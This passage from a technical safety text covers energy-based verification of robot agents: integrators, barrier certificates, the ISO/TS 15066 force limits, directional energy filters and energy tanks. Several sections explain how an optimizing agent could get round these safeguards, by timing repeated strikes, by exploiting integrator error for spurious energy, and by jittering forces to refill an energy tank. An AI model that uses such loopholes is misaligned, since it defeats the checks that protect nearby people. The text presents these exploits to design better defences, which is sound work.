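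These results hold only for short steps. McLachlan and colleagues found that leapfrog and the midpoint rule both become unstable on the Hénon–Heiles system at a step of about 0.9, although the modified energy gives no warning of it. They attribute this to the "exponentially small" terms, which are no longer small at that step size. (Corless's run, described in the previous section, happened to survive a longer step.)

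McLachlan and colleagues give an integrator with α = 0 and β negative, which works for almost any potential. It has seven substeps, three of which run backward in time. But a verifier can usually avoid the problem more easily by requiring the system to start far enough below the escape energy. For drift-kick-drift on the Hénon–Heiles system, the leading correction is at most about 0.047h² at or below the escape energy. At h = 0.1, a start 0.0005 below 1/6 therefore has a modified energy below the passes, and at h = 0.2 a margin of 0.002 is enough. The required margin shrinks with the square of the step, so for any fixed margin all sufficiently short steps are safe. A full proof also has to bound the higher-order terms and the drift.

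### When energy does not confine

Many objects a robot handles are not in a potential well. A box on a level floor has the same potential energy everywhere, so its Hill region is the whole floor. The energy bound then limits only the box's speed, so the box can travel at most its top speed times the time horizon.

For example, suppose a 4 kg trolley rolls freely on a level floor with at most 2 joules of energy, and a person stands 2.5 m away. Its speed is at most √(2 × 2/4) = 1 m/s, so it can't reach the person in less than 2.5 seconds. If the physical energy in the simulator can be 5% too high, the top speed becomes 1.025 m/s and the claim holds for 2.4 seconds. Extending the claim to ten seconds would require a top speed of 0.25 m/s, which means a sixteenth of the original energy. The claim doesn't cover what happens after its time horizon, or account for energy the agent adds.

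The first-exit argument still works here if we make the region large enough to hold everything the trolley can reach within the horizon. On a level floor the forces are the same everywhere, so enlarging the region does not worsen the constants in the theorem.

Rotation is similar, except that a full turn returns the object to where it started. The pendulum H = p²/2 − cos q swings within a limited range of angles if its energy is below 1. Above 1 it goes over the top, so an energy bound above 1 excludes no position on the circle. A time horizon helps here as it does for the trolley. An arm that turns freely about a vertical axis with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and 1 joule of energy rotates at up to 2 radians per second, so a quarter turn takes at least 0.79 seconds.

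Falling is the hardest of these cases because potential energy keeps turning into kinetic energy on the way down, so the top speed depends on how far the object can fall. If the model has no floor, the speed has no limit. A 1 kg tool at rest 1 m above a floor has 9.8 joules of energy relative to the floor, so it can't rise above 1 m or move faster than 4.4 m/s before it lands.

### Barrier certificates and step-by-step enclosures

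An energy limit is a special case of a barrier certificate, which is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from at most zero to positive as the system moves. If a system conserves its energy H, then H − E is a barrier certificate whenever every starting state has energy at most E and every unsafe state has more. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) shows that the set of states with B ≤ 0 contains every reachable state, so any barrier certificate also limits where the system can go.

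Other certificates can be much tighter than the energy bound. For example, suppose a weight with unit mass on a spring with unit stiffness is released from rest at q = 1, with a friction force of −2p, which is enough to stop it from overshooting. Its energy never rises, but this only confines it to positions between −1 and 1. The sum q + p starts at 1 and changes at the rate −(q + p), so it never becomes negative. If q reached zero, p could not be negative, so the weight could not cross to the left. We can therefore rule out every negative position using q + p, a function unrelated to the energy.

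Software can search for such functions. *Using SOS and Sublevel Set Volume Minimization* (2019) looks for polynomials that obey energy-like inequalities and picks one whose sublevel set has a small volume. The amount of computation depends on the degree allowed for the polynomial. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) reports that for a fixed degree, computation grows polynomially with the number of variables, but that the quality of the bound depends heavily on the degree. A six-joint arm has 12 state variables, so a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 1,820 coefficients and one of degree 6 has up to 18,564. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out.

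A verifier can instead compute an enclosure of the reachable set and advance it through time. Unlike the energy bound, this shows when the system could be in a given region. The most accurate methods follow the boundary of the set on a grid in state space by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes their computational complexity as exponential, and Shen (2019), in *Advances in Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, puts the practical limit at about five state variables. Other methods advance simpler shapes, though Shen cites a system with six state variables for which a tight enclosure needed a shape described by 2,406 numbers.

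Boxes take the least computation of any shape, since they need only an upper and a lower limit for each variable, but they can be very loose. On the unit spring, the standard box method makes the uncertainty in position grow at a rate equal to the uncertainty in momentum, and vice versa, so both grow like eᵗ. An initial uncertainty of 0.001 becomes 0.54 after one oscillation, although the true uncertainty does not grow at all. Most states in that box have the wrong energy. Scott (2019), in *Rapid and Accurate Uncertainty Propagation for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, reports that fast box methods often enclose large regions that violate conservation laws. Scott and Shen therefore use these laws to trim the box as it advances.

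Shen tested this on a model of predators and prey, with x for the prey and y for the predators. They change at the rates u₁x(1 − y) and u₂y(x − 1), where u₁ is within 0.01 of 3 and u₂ is within 0.01 of 1. The model does not describe a machine, but it conserves a quantity that plays the role of energy:

u₂(x − ln x) + u₁(y − ln y)

The table shows Shen's results for ten seconds starting from x = 1.2, y = 1.1, followed by what the conserved quantity gives without simulation.

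| Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.002 s | bounds soon diverge |
| Polyhedra | 0.050 s | much looser than trimmed boxes |
| Taylor models (polynomials with error bounds) | 0.59 s | about as tight as trimmed boxes |
| Boxes trimmed with the conserved quantity | 0.024 s | very tight |
| Conserved quantity alone | hand calculation | x from 0.76 to 1.28, y from 0.86 to 1.16, at all times |

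The true populations complete their cycle more than twice in ten seconds, so no method could give a much narrower range for the whole run. The conserved quantity is enough to bound how large x can ever get. To determine whether x can be large at a particular moment, a verifier has to advance an enclosure to that moment, and trimming makes this computationally practical.

Trimming can also help when a system has no known conserved quantity, as in a wastewater treatment model that Scott describes. His group added two variables, defined as combinations of the existing ones in which the most troublesome terms cancel, and used these definitions to trim the boxes. The resulting bounds stayed tight for 20 simulated days, while those from plain boxes diverged quickly.

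### Adding other conserved quantities

Momentum can exclude motions that energy allows. Suppose two 1 kg pucks joined by a spring slide on a level table, and we push them apart at 0.5 m/s each. Their total energy is 0.25 joules, which is enough for the pair to travel together at 0.5 m/s and be 30 m away after a minute. But their total momentum is zero, and without outside forces it stays zero, so their centre of mass never moves. Similarly, the falling tool has enough energy to move 2 m sideways during the fall, but it has no horizontal momentum, so it falls straight down.

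Angular momentum can rescue a bound that energy alone does not provide. Suppose a planet starts at distance 1 from its sun, moving sideways at 80% of the speed for a circular orbit. Energy keeps it within a distance of 1.47 but lets it come arbitrarily close to the sun, where its momentum has no limit. The sublevel set is therefore not finite, and the theorem does not apply. The planet's angular momentum is 0.8, which requires a sideways speed of 0.8/r at distance r. The kinetic energy is then at least 0.32/r², so the distance r must satisfy

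0.32/r² − 1/r ≤ −0.68

This confines the planet to distances between 0.47 and 1.

The simulator also has to conserve the extra quantity. Gauckler and colleagues note that leapfrog preserves angular momentum in this problem. Each kick pushes the planet along the line to the sun, and each drift moves it in the direction of its momentum, so neither changes the angular momentum. The limits on the distance still shift slightly because H̃ differs from H.

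Integrable systems have as many independent conserved quantities as coordinates, which confine their motion to much smaller surfaces than conservation of energy alone would. In *Numerical invariant tori of symplectic integrators for integrable Hamiltonian systems*, Ding and Shang (2018) prove that with short enough steps, a symplectic integrator also keeps the motion from most starting states on such surfaces, and in exact arithmetic it does so forever. But the starting states that the theorem covers form a set full of tiny gaps, and no measurement is precise enough to show that a state belongs to the set, so a safety claim has to cover the states in the gaps as well.

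## From total energy to the speed and force of a single object

A bound on a system's total energy also limits the speed of every object in it. Let E be the highest physical energy the system can have, including the allowance for the gap between H and the modified energy H̃, and let V_min be the lowest possible potential energy. As we saw in the previous section, the total kinetic energy is at most E − V_min. No single object can have more than the total, so an object of mass m and speed v satisfies

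½mv² ≤ E − V_min  and therefore  v ≤ √(2(E − V_min)/m)

We find V_min by imagining every weight on the floor and every spring relaxed. In the formula, v is the speed of the object's centre of mass, and parts of a spinning object can move faster. The tip of a uniform rod, for instance, can reach twice the speed the formula gives.

The limit allows for all the energy ending up in one object, which makes it very loose for light ones. With 10 joules in total, the limit is 2.2 m/s for a 4 kg trolley but 45 m/s for a 10 g screw. Stored energy loosens the limit further. A 1 kg tool on a shelf 2 m above the floor stores 19.6 joules, and adding it to the world model raises the screw's limit to 77 m/s, even if the tool never comes near the screw. A verifier can leave out the tool's energy only after showing that nothing can knock the tool down, or that its energy can't reach the screw.

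### How much energy a collision transfers

Objects mostly exchange energy by colliding. Suppose a mass m₁ moving at speed u hits a mass m₂ at rest head-on. Their total momentum stays the same, and they separate at e times the speed at which they approached, where e is the coefficient of restitution. These two conditions give the struck object a speed of

(1 + e) m₁u/(m₁ + m₂)

In an elastic collision, which loses no energy, e = 1. The struck object then receives the fraction

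4m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)²

of the energy, as Santos, de Oliveira and Nelson (2012), in *Impedance of rigid bodies in one-dimensional elastic collisions*, also derive. All the energy passes over only if the masses are equal. If the 4 kg trolley hits the screw with 10 joules, it passes on just 1% of its energy and the screw leaves at 4.5 m/s, a tenth of its limit. A single strike never sends a resting object off at more than twice the speed of whatever hit it.

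This much lower figure cannot replace the energy limit, because other objects can come between the trolley and the screw. Santos and colleagues show that an intermediate object increases the energy transferred if its mass lies between the other two, and that the best mass is their geometric mean. For the trolley and the screw, this is 0.2 kg, and the screw then leaves at 8.1 m/s. With nine well-chosen objects in between, it leaves at 29 m/s. *Extremal collision sequences of particles on a line* shows that an infinitely long elastic chain would transfer all the energy, and the screw would leave at 45 m/s. Real collisions lose energy, so beyond some length a longer chain makes the last object slower.

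Two objects and a floor are enough to reach the limit exactly. *The Hertz contact in chain elastic collisions* (Patrício, 2004) considers two elastic balls that fall together, one above the other. The lower ball bounces first and then hits the upper one. If the upper ball has a third of the lower ball's mass, the lower ball stops and the upper one leaves with all the energy, at twice the speed of the fall. A much lighter upper ball leaves at up to three times the speed of the fall. These results assume that the two impacts happen one after the other. In a second model, where the balls deform and all touch at the same time, a very light upper ball leaves at only about the speed of the fall. The result of a collision therefore depends on how the simulator models contact, but the energy limit holds for both models.

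### Repeated strikes by a slow arm

Engineers often limit only the robot arm's kinetic energy, because the arm is what they control. This does not limit the energy of an object that the arm can strike repeatedly.

Suppose an object bounces between a fixed wall and an arm, with the same coefficient of restitution e at both. After each strike the arm pulls back, and it then meets the returning object at speed V again. Let w be the object's speed as it leaves the arm. It comes back from the wall at ew, so it and the arm approach each other at ew + V and separate at e(ew + V). Since the arm itself is moving at V, the object now leaves at

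w′ = V + e(ew + V) = (1 + e)V + e²w

The speed stops growing when w′ = w, which gives

w = (1 + e)V/(1 − e²) = V/(1 − e)

An object that starts at rest approaches this speed from below. Oliveira and Leonel (2011), in *The Feigenbaum's δ for a high dissipative bouncing ball model*, give the same rule with separate coefficients for the wall and the moving surface. (In their printed version, the minus sign before the product of the two coefficients should be a plus.)

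The timing of the strikes matters a great deal. *When chaos meets thermodynamics* (Leonel, 2026) studies a particle in a container with a vibrating wall, where the hits come at effectively random moments and some of them slow the particle down. The table compares the particle's long-run root-mean-square speed with the result of deliberate strikes. For the vibrating container, V is the peak speed of the wall. The comparison is only rough because the geometry differs from that of the arm and wall.

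| e | Speed after the first strike | Limit for deliberate strikes | Strikes needed for 90% of the limit | Speed with randomly timed hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5V | 2V | 2 | 0.87V |
| 0.9 | 1.9V | 10V | 11 | 2.2V |
| 0.99 | 1.99V | 100V | 115 | 7.1V |
| 1 | 2V | none | – | none |

An optimizing agent can learn to time its strikes, so a test with random actions may greatly underestimate how fast the agent can make an object move.

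Suppose a 4 kg arm has a kinetic energy limit of 0.5 joules, so it can move at up to 0.5 m/s. With e = 0.9, a 100 g object can approach 5 m/s and 1.25 joules, 2.5 times the arm's limit. The formula assumes the arm is too heavy to slow down during a strike. If the arm coasts through each strike and loses some speed, the speed the object can approach falls from 10V to 8V. Its energy is then 0.8 joules, still above the arm's limit. The energy comes from the motors, which bring the arm back up to speed after each strike. A verifier therefore has to limit the combined energy of the arm and the object, and count the work the motors do.

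### From energy to force on the body

An object's speed and mass do not yet tell us whether it will hurt someone. The usual estimate comes from a model with two masses and a spring, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive step by step. An object of mass m_R approaches a body part of mass m_H at speed v, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives this speed as m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment has gone into the tissue:

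E_s = ½μv²,  where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/2k, so the peak force is

F = √(2E_s k) = v√(μk)

The object rebounds only after this peak, so the coefficient of restitution doesn't affect the force of a single impact. It does largely determine how fast repeated strikes can make an object move.

The mass m_H matters because a body part that can recoil absorbs only part of the energy. A free hand counts as 0.6 kg, so a 4 kg object transfers 13% of its kinetic energy to the tissue. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't recoil and the tissue absorbs all the energy.

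### The ISO limits

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets force limits for robots that share a workspace with people. The limits come largely from a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force, except on the face and skull.

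The next table gives the largest kinetic energy and speed that a 4 kg object may have when it hits someone, calculated from the force limits, stiffnesses and body masses in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. The column for a free body part uses the force limit for brief contact. The column for a trapped body part uses the limit for sustained contact and assumes no recoil, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli recommend.

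| Body part | Sustained force limit | Tissue stiffness | Free to recoil | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.054 J, 0.16 m/s | 0.028 J, 0.12 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 4.0 J, 1.4 m/s | 0.13 J, 0.26 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 1.7 J, 0.93 m/s | 0.39 J, 0.44 m/s |

These energies are small compared with the 10 joules we started with. In the model, 10 joules absorbed by the face would produce a peak force of about 1,200 N, nearly 19 times the limit. A free hand can take about 140 times as much kinetic energy from this object as a trapped face can, so no single safety limit in joules is sensible for all contacts.

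A small, fast object can hit harder than a slow, heavy one. The 4 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s would hit a face with about 200 N. The 100 g object, moving at 4 m/s after repeated strikes from the arm, would hit with about 340 N. Neither force is acceptable, but checking only the arm would miss the larger one.

A robot's effective mass in a collision is harder to determine than the mass of a loose object, because it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the payload's mass plus half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli use this rule to calculate an effective mass of 5.5 kg for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. At that mass, the arm's speed limit is 0.15 m/s near a free face and 0.10 m/s near a trapped one. They warn that the rule usually overestimates the effective mass but underestimates it in some postures,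 which makes the speed limit too high in those postures. An object in the gripper adds to the arm's effective mass, but once the arm releases it, only the object's own mass counts.

The specification can also be read in four ways for a sudden impact on a trapped body part, as Kirschner and colleagues (2022) show in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli point out that the specification accounts for trapping by changing the permitted force but not the recoil, so it may underestimate the risk. For the hand in our table, keeping the recoil in the calculation would permit 1.0 joule instead of 0.13.

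ISO has since moved most of these requirements into its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025. The force limits are unchanged and now form Annex M, which the table of contents in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition, marks as informative, meaning guidance rather than requirements. The standard applies to workplaces with adult workers and excludes service robots and consumer products, so a safety argument for a household robot can use the limits but cannot claim compliance by meeting them. The limits may also change. ISO already expected them to evolve when it published the original specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body, lists a successor on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

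### Limiting only the energy of approach

Limits low enough to protect a face make a robot slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticizes most methods of this kind for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when the person is far away. A limit on total kinetic energy also slows the robot because it counts motion that could not contribute to the expected impact.

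Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, therefore limit only the energy with which the arm approaches a given point, such as a person's hand. They split the arm's kinetic energy into two parts. The part they limit is

K_d = ½m_d v_d²

where v_d is the speed of the gripper towards the hand and m_d is the arm's effective mass in that direction. The remainder belongs to sideways motion and to joint movements that do not bring the gripper closer, and they leave it unlimited. When the gripper moves away from the hand, they count K_d as zero. A control barrier function, here the energy budget minus K_d, keeps the approach energy within the budget by changing the motor commands as little as possible. The filter needs a model of the arm but no access to the inner workings of the controller, so it could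 also supervise a learned one, although the experiments used a conventional controller.

Tests on a Franka Emika Panda robot arm reaching for a target compared the filter, which had a budget of 0.05 joules, with one that applied the same budget to total kinetic energy.

| Filter | Peak approach energy | Peak total kinetic energy | Peak gripper speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 J | 1.88 J | 0.61 m/s |
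| Limit on total energy | below 0.01 J | about 0.05 J | 0.14 m/s |
| Limit on approach energy | about 0.05 J | 1.56 J | 0.56 m/s |

With the limit on total energy, the arm used less than a fifth of the approach energy the limit allowed, because other motion accounted for most of the total. Limiting only the approach energy let the gripper reach four times the peak speed it reached under the total limit, or 92% of its speed without a filter. These speeds include motion in all directions, so they don't measure how fast the gripper moved towards the protected point.

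The result depends on knowing where the person is. The arm's total kinetic energy reached 1.56 joules, about 31 times the budget, and the filter would not have limited an impact with someone standing to the side. When the researchers set the filter to protect a direction at right angles to the motion, it hardly intervened, and the gripper reached 0.57 m/s. With a diagonal direction, the gripper reached 0.51 m/s. When the arm moved in a circle, the filter cut the peak approach energy from 0.16 joules to about 0.05 but did not limit the retreat. It also altered the sideways motion somewhat, because slowing the arm in one direction changed how the arm followed the rest of the circle.

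In all these trials, the researchers specified the protected direction in advance. They leave uncertain directions and several simultaneous contacts to future work, and recommend limiting total energy when the direction is unknown. Part of the safety argument for a directional limit therefore depends on the system that locates people rather than on the arm's dynamics.

A separate experiment tested contact with a soft object, using a larger budget of 0.25 joules. The peak force fell from 13.4 N without the filter to 10.3 N with it, a 23% reduction. This agrees with the model's prediction that less approach energy means less force, but the evidence is weak because there was only one trial with the filter and one without, and the researchers estimated the forces from joint sensors instead of measuring them at the contact. They do not claim that the filter meets the limits for any body part.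 In both trials, a force of about 9 N remained after the impact because the controller kept pushing towards its target.

### Harm that a kinetic energy limit does not cover

The remaining 9 N is harmless, but in general a motor can keep pushing without any kinetic energy. An arm that presses a hand against a table with 200 N is standing still, so it satisfies any limit on kinetic energy while exceeding the ISO limit for sustained force by more than 40%. The arm also does almost no work once the tissue has stopped yielding, so even a budget for total energy would not make it release the hand. A safety argument for places where someone could get trapped needs a separate limit on force and a way to release the person.

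Trapping also raises the peak force of the impact. The approach budget of 0.05 joules would produce a peak of 87 N on a trapped face, above the limit of 65 N. On a face that is free to move, the same budget would be within the limit for an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg.

A small contact area can make even a weak force dangerous. The tabulated force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and sharp tools concentrate the same force on a much smaller area. The 10.3 N peak from the contact experiment would be unremarkable from a padded gripper, but on a tool tip with an area of one square millimetre it would exceed 1,000 N per square centimetre. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli associate pressures this high with a needle, and pressures below 50 N per square centimetre with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The verifier therefore needs information about what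 the arm is holding and which way the sharp end points.

A light touch can also release energy stored elsewhere. Pushing the 1 kg tool the last centimetre to the edge of its shelf with a force of 3 N takes 0.03 joules, which is within the approach budget. If the tool then falls 1 m onto a hand resting on a workbench, it hits with 9.8 joules, about 75 times what the ISO values allow for a trapped hand. A light touch can also release the energy in a compressed spring or a pressurized cylinder.

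The limit at the start of this section covers the falling tool only if the world model includes the shelf, because the tool's height then counts towards E − V_min. A limit on the arm's kinetic energy doesn't cover the tool at all. ISO 10218-2:2025 likewise deals with hazardous stored energy and falling objects in clauses separate from the limits on contact force.

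## Accounting for the agent's control inputs

An agent's motors add energy to the system, so a conserved energy no longer limits the motion by itself. Over a horizon T, the energy balance is

E(T) = E(0) + W − D

where W is the work that motors and other outside forces supply and D is the energy lost to friction and damping. Since D is never negative, a verifier that wants an upper limit can leave it out and look only for a limit on W. (The next section deals with the work of contact forces.)

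### Limits from power and force

Power is work per unit of time, or force times speed. If the motors deliver at most P watts, then

E(T) ≤ E(0) + PT

A limit on force takes one more step, because the same force delivers more power to a faster object. If we measure energy from the lowest possible potential energy, the speed limit from the previous section is √(2E/m). A force of at most F then raises the energy at a rate of at most F√(2E/m). Dividing by 2√E turns this into a constant growth rate for √E, and so

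√E(T) ≤ √E(0) + FT/√(2m)

A force of 10 N acting on 1 kg from rest for 2 seconds can therefore supply at most 200 joules. A free mass reaches this limit, ending up at 20 m/s. A 100 g object could receive 2,000 joules from the same force over the same time. For an arm with several joints, the largest possible value of √(τᵀM⁻¹τ) replaces F/√m, where τ lists the joint torques and M is the arm's mass matrix.

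Using both limits gives a tighter bound than using either alone. If the motors that push the 1 kg mass are also limited to 20 W, the force limit sets the bound for the first 0.2 seconds and the power limit sets it after that. The bound after 2 seconds is then 38 joules, compared with 200 joules from the force limit alone.

Both limits grow with the horizon and soon exceed what a person can tolerate. Under the ISO values in the previous section, a trapped face may absorb at most 0.028 joules. A push of 10 N gives a 4 kg object that much energy in 0.05 seconds, over a distance of 2.8 mm. For longer horizons, something has to track the energy during the run and intervene, which only helps if the simulator computes the work correctly.

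### Spurious work from the integrator

The theorem on the modified energy H̃ requires that H alone drive the motion, but an agent can choose a new force at every step. If the force u stays constant during each step, we can still apply the theorem one step at a time. A constant force has the potential −uq, so for that one step the simulator integrates a frictionless system with energy H − uq. In the leading correction that McLachlan and colleagues give, we replace V′ with V′ − u. The step then nearly conserves

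H − uq + h²[αV″v² + β(V′ − u)²/m]

When we expand the square, the u² term is constant during the step and drops out. The terms without u make up the old modified energy H̃. What remains is

ΔH̃ = uΔq + (2βh²/m) uΔV′

where Δ marks the change over the step. The first term is the work that an ordinary energy account records, force times displacement. The second term appears in no such account. For drift-kick-drift leapfrog, β is 1/12, and ΔV′ is approximately V″Δq. Adding up the steps gives, to leading order,

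spurious energy = (h²/6m) ∫ V″(q) u dq

Unlike the spurious energy, the difference between H̃ and H cannot build up over repeated cycles, because it depends only on the current state.

On a spring, V″ is the constant stiffness k, and the integral equals k times the recorded work, so an agent whose recorded work adds up to zero gains no spurious energy. If the stiffness varies along the path, the agent can gain spurious energy with zero total recorded work by pushing forward where the stiffness is high and backward where it is low.

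Suppose a 1 kg object moves along a track with a stiffness of 100 N/m over one metre and almost none over another, with a smooth transition between them. The agent pushes forward with 10 N over the stiff metre, lets go during the transition, and pushes backward with 10 N over the soft metre. The recorded work is 10 − 10 = 0 joules. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the spurious energy is

(0.01²/6) × 100 × 10 × 1 ≈ 0.017 joules

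If the ends of the track send the object back, the agent can do the same on the return, pushing with the motion over the stiff metre and against it over the soft one. Two passes supply more energy than a trapped face may absorb. At two passes a second, the simulated object gains 2 joules a minute that no recorded work accounts for. The agent has to reverse the force when the motion reverses, because applying the same force at each position in both directions would lose on the return what it had gained.

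Kick-drift-kick leapfrog and the midpoint rule have β = −1/24, so their spurious energy is half as large and has the opposite sign. An agent can exploit either method by reversing the pattern.

The verifier can close this gap in at least three ways. The simplest is to add a line to the energy budget. If the stiffness lies between k_min and k_max, the force never exceeds F, and the object travels a total distance L, the spurious energy is at most

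(h²/6m) [k̄W + ½F(k_max − k_min)L]

where k̄ is the average of k_min and k_max, and W is the recorded work. For the track, this formula gives exactly the 0.017 joules we found, so no agent with the same limits could do better. Since L keeps growing, this line of the budget grows with the horizon. Cutting the step to one millisecond makes it 100 times smaller. As before, a full proof also has to bound the higher-order terms.

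Alternatively, the simulator can record the spurious energy at each step. In drift-kick-drift, each step changes the kinetic energy by exactly (u − V′)Δq, with V′ evaluated at the halfway position. The integrator therefore creates ΔV − V′Δq of energy, which the simulator can compute at any step size. Like monitoring H̃, this covers only the runs actually simulated.

A third option is the discrete gradient method from the first section. With an added force u, H changes by exactly uΔq at every step, by the same algebra as before, so the method introduces no spurious work. The simulator must still solve an equation at each step and choose the right solution.

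### Damping

Damping can absorb small amounts of spurious energy. On the 2 m of track where the agent pushes, an average drag of 0.0083 N would cancel the energy gained on each pass. But a verifier can rely on this only if the integrator handles damping correctly, and the basic theorem does not cover damping.

*Geometric Integration of Hamiltonian Systems Perturbed by Rayleigh Damping* (Modin and Söderlind, 2011) extends the analysis of the modified energy H̃ to drag forces proportional to velocity. The method applies half a step of damping, a full drift-kick-drift leapfrog step, then another half step of damping. It solves the damping steps exactly, which only shrinks the momentum. For short steps, this never raises H̃, because H̃ contains only even powers of momentum and the ordinary kinetic energy dominates them. The leapfrog step conserves H̃ up to the usual exponentially small error.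 H̃ therefore falls at every step or rises by no more than that error. The required step size does not depend on how weak the damping is.

Modin and Söderlind tested this method and two variants on a lightly damped pendulum released from 162°, with steps between 0.1 and 1. The amount of energy lost hardly depended on the step size, and the energy error appeared to stay bounded. With Heun's method, a common integrator of the same order, the pendulum lost too little energy. The shortfall depended strongly on the step size, and the error grew steadily.

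The theorem does not include an agent's forces, so the budget still needs a separate term for the spurious work. The verifier should subtract the losses, D, only if there is evidence that the real machine has at least that much friction. A budget without D stays valid even if a bearing has less friction than the model assumes.

### Passivity

Engineers have three common ways to limit the energy an agent can supply. The oldest is to require that the robot be passive. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, define this with an inequality that must hold for every input and at every time:

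stored energy now − stored energy at the start ≤ energy supplied from outside

For a robot, "outside" means whatever the robot touches. The controller and any energy it stores count as part of the robot. Many controllers imitate a damped spring that pulls the gripper towards a target point. The spring exists only in software, but the motors produce its force, so its energy counts as stored energy.

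Such a controller is passive while the target and the stiffness stay fixed. An agent that changes either can add energy without any outside supply. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, moving the target 3 cm away from a gripper at rest stores 0.45 joules. Raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m when the target is 3 cm from the gripper adds 0.3 joules.

The main benefit of passivity is stable contact with unknown objects. If two passive systems exchange energy without creating any, the combined system is also passive, so nobody needs a model of the object the robot will touch. Califano, Rashad and colleagues cite a proof that for any robot that is not passive, someone can construct a passive environment in which contact becomes unstable. But some tasks, such as walking, cannot be done passively because they need a continuous supply of energy.

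The weak point is that the inequality does not limit the energy stored at the start. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, showed how quickly a controller can release this energy. They tied a robot arm down with a string and raised its target by 25 cm. The controller's virtual spring, with a stiffness of 200 N/m, pulled with 50 N and stored 6.25 joules. When they released the string, the arm shot upwards and its kinetic energy reached about 1.7 joules, 13 times what a trapped hand may absorb. The controller was still passive after the release, because passivity requires only that such a controller's target and stiffness stay fixed, and both did.

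### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a software variable that tracks how much energy the controller may still use. It starts at a chosen value. When the motors do work on the arm, the controller subtracts that work from the tank, and when the arm's motion drives the motors, the controller adds the energy back. The sum of the arm's energy and the tank's content can then rise only through outside forces. If the tank falls below a small reserve, the controller switches off any command that would draw more energy.

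The tank works with any controller, including a learned one, because it needs only the forces and the motion. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses the tank to limit an arm's kinetic energy in free motion to the arm's initial energy plus the tank's initial content, minus the reserve. Unlike the limit derived from power, this limit does not grow with the horizon.

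In an example from Califano, Rashad and colleagues, a force of 1 N accelerates a 1 kg mass from rest, with 1 joule in the tank. The tank is empty after 1.41 seconds, when the mass has moved one metre and has 1 joule of kinetic energy. Some designers had hoped to avoid the switch-off by describing the tank with an exponential function, which never reaches zero. Califano, Rashad and colleagues show that this changes only the coordinate, which goes to minus infinity at the same 1.41 seconds.

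When the command is switched off, the mass keeps its joule of kinetic energy and coasts. The switch-off can also interrupt a task, so the tank needs enough energy to finish it. Zanella, Palli and colleagues call the smallest sufficient amount the "task energy" in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023). This amount is hard to know in advance because it depends on the task and on how the agent performs it.

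A less obvious problem is that sampling can let an agent add energy to the tank without taking any from the mass it pushes. A digital controller measures the speed at fixed intervals and holds its force constant in between. The problem arises if the tank's content is reduced by force times measured speed times the length of the interval, δ. Suppose an agent pushes a resting 1 kg mass with +10 N for one millisecond and then −10 N for the next, over and over. At the start of each forward push the speed is zero, so the tank loses nothing. At the start of each backward push the speed is 0.01 m/s, so the tank gains 0.0001 joules. The mass has gained no energy over the two milliseconds, but the tank now holds more, which the agent can use later for a real push. This jitter turns a numerical error into energy, as the twitching of Sims's creatures did. The tank gains 0.05 joules a second in this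 example, and would gain 1.7 joules a second with 30 updates a second.

The remedy is for the controller to measure the displacement during each interval with position sensors and deduct force times displacement from the reserve. For a constant force, this product is exactly the work done. The reserve must also cover the most energy the agent can draw in one interval. For a 10 N force on a 1 kg mass moving at 1 m/s, that is 0.01 joules at 1,000 updates a second but 0.39 joules at 30.

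Even correct energy accounting doesn't limit how fast the tank empties. Califano, Rashad and colleagues warn that an agent can draw a large store of energy quickly, and that refilling the tank during a task makes this worse. Some designs therefore cap the tank's content or add a "valve" that limits the power drawn from it. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note that with a very large tank, the controller behaves as if there were no tank until the tank runs empty. A tank that large mainly serves to complete the formal proof of passivity.

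### Barrier functions on kinetic energy

A control barrier function can limit the arm's kinetic energy K directly, without tracking past work. Califano, Logmans and Roozing use K_max − K, where K_max is the limit. Their filter lets the kinetic energy rise only at a rate of

dK/dt ≤ γ(K_max − K)

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, the agent can accelerate freely. As K approaches K_max, the permitted power shrinks to zero. Like the directional filter in the previous section, this one changes the agent's torques only as much as the rule requires.

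Califano, Logmans and Roozing prove that the filter's correction never adds energy to the arm. The filter intervenes only when the agent requests more power than the rule allows, so the corrected command delivers less power than the requested one. A passive controller therefore stays passive with the filter in place, and the filter needs no tank.

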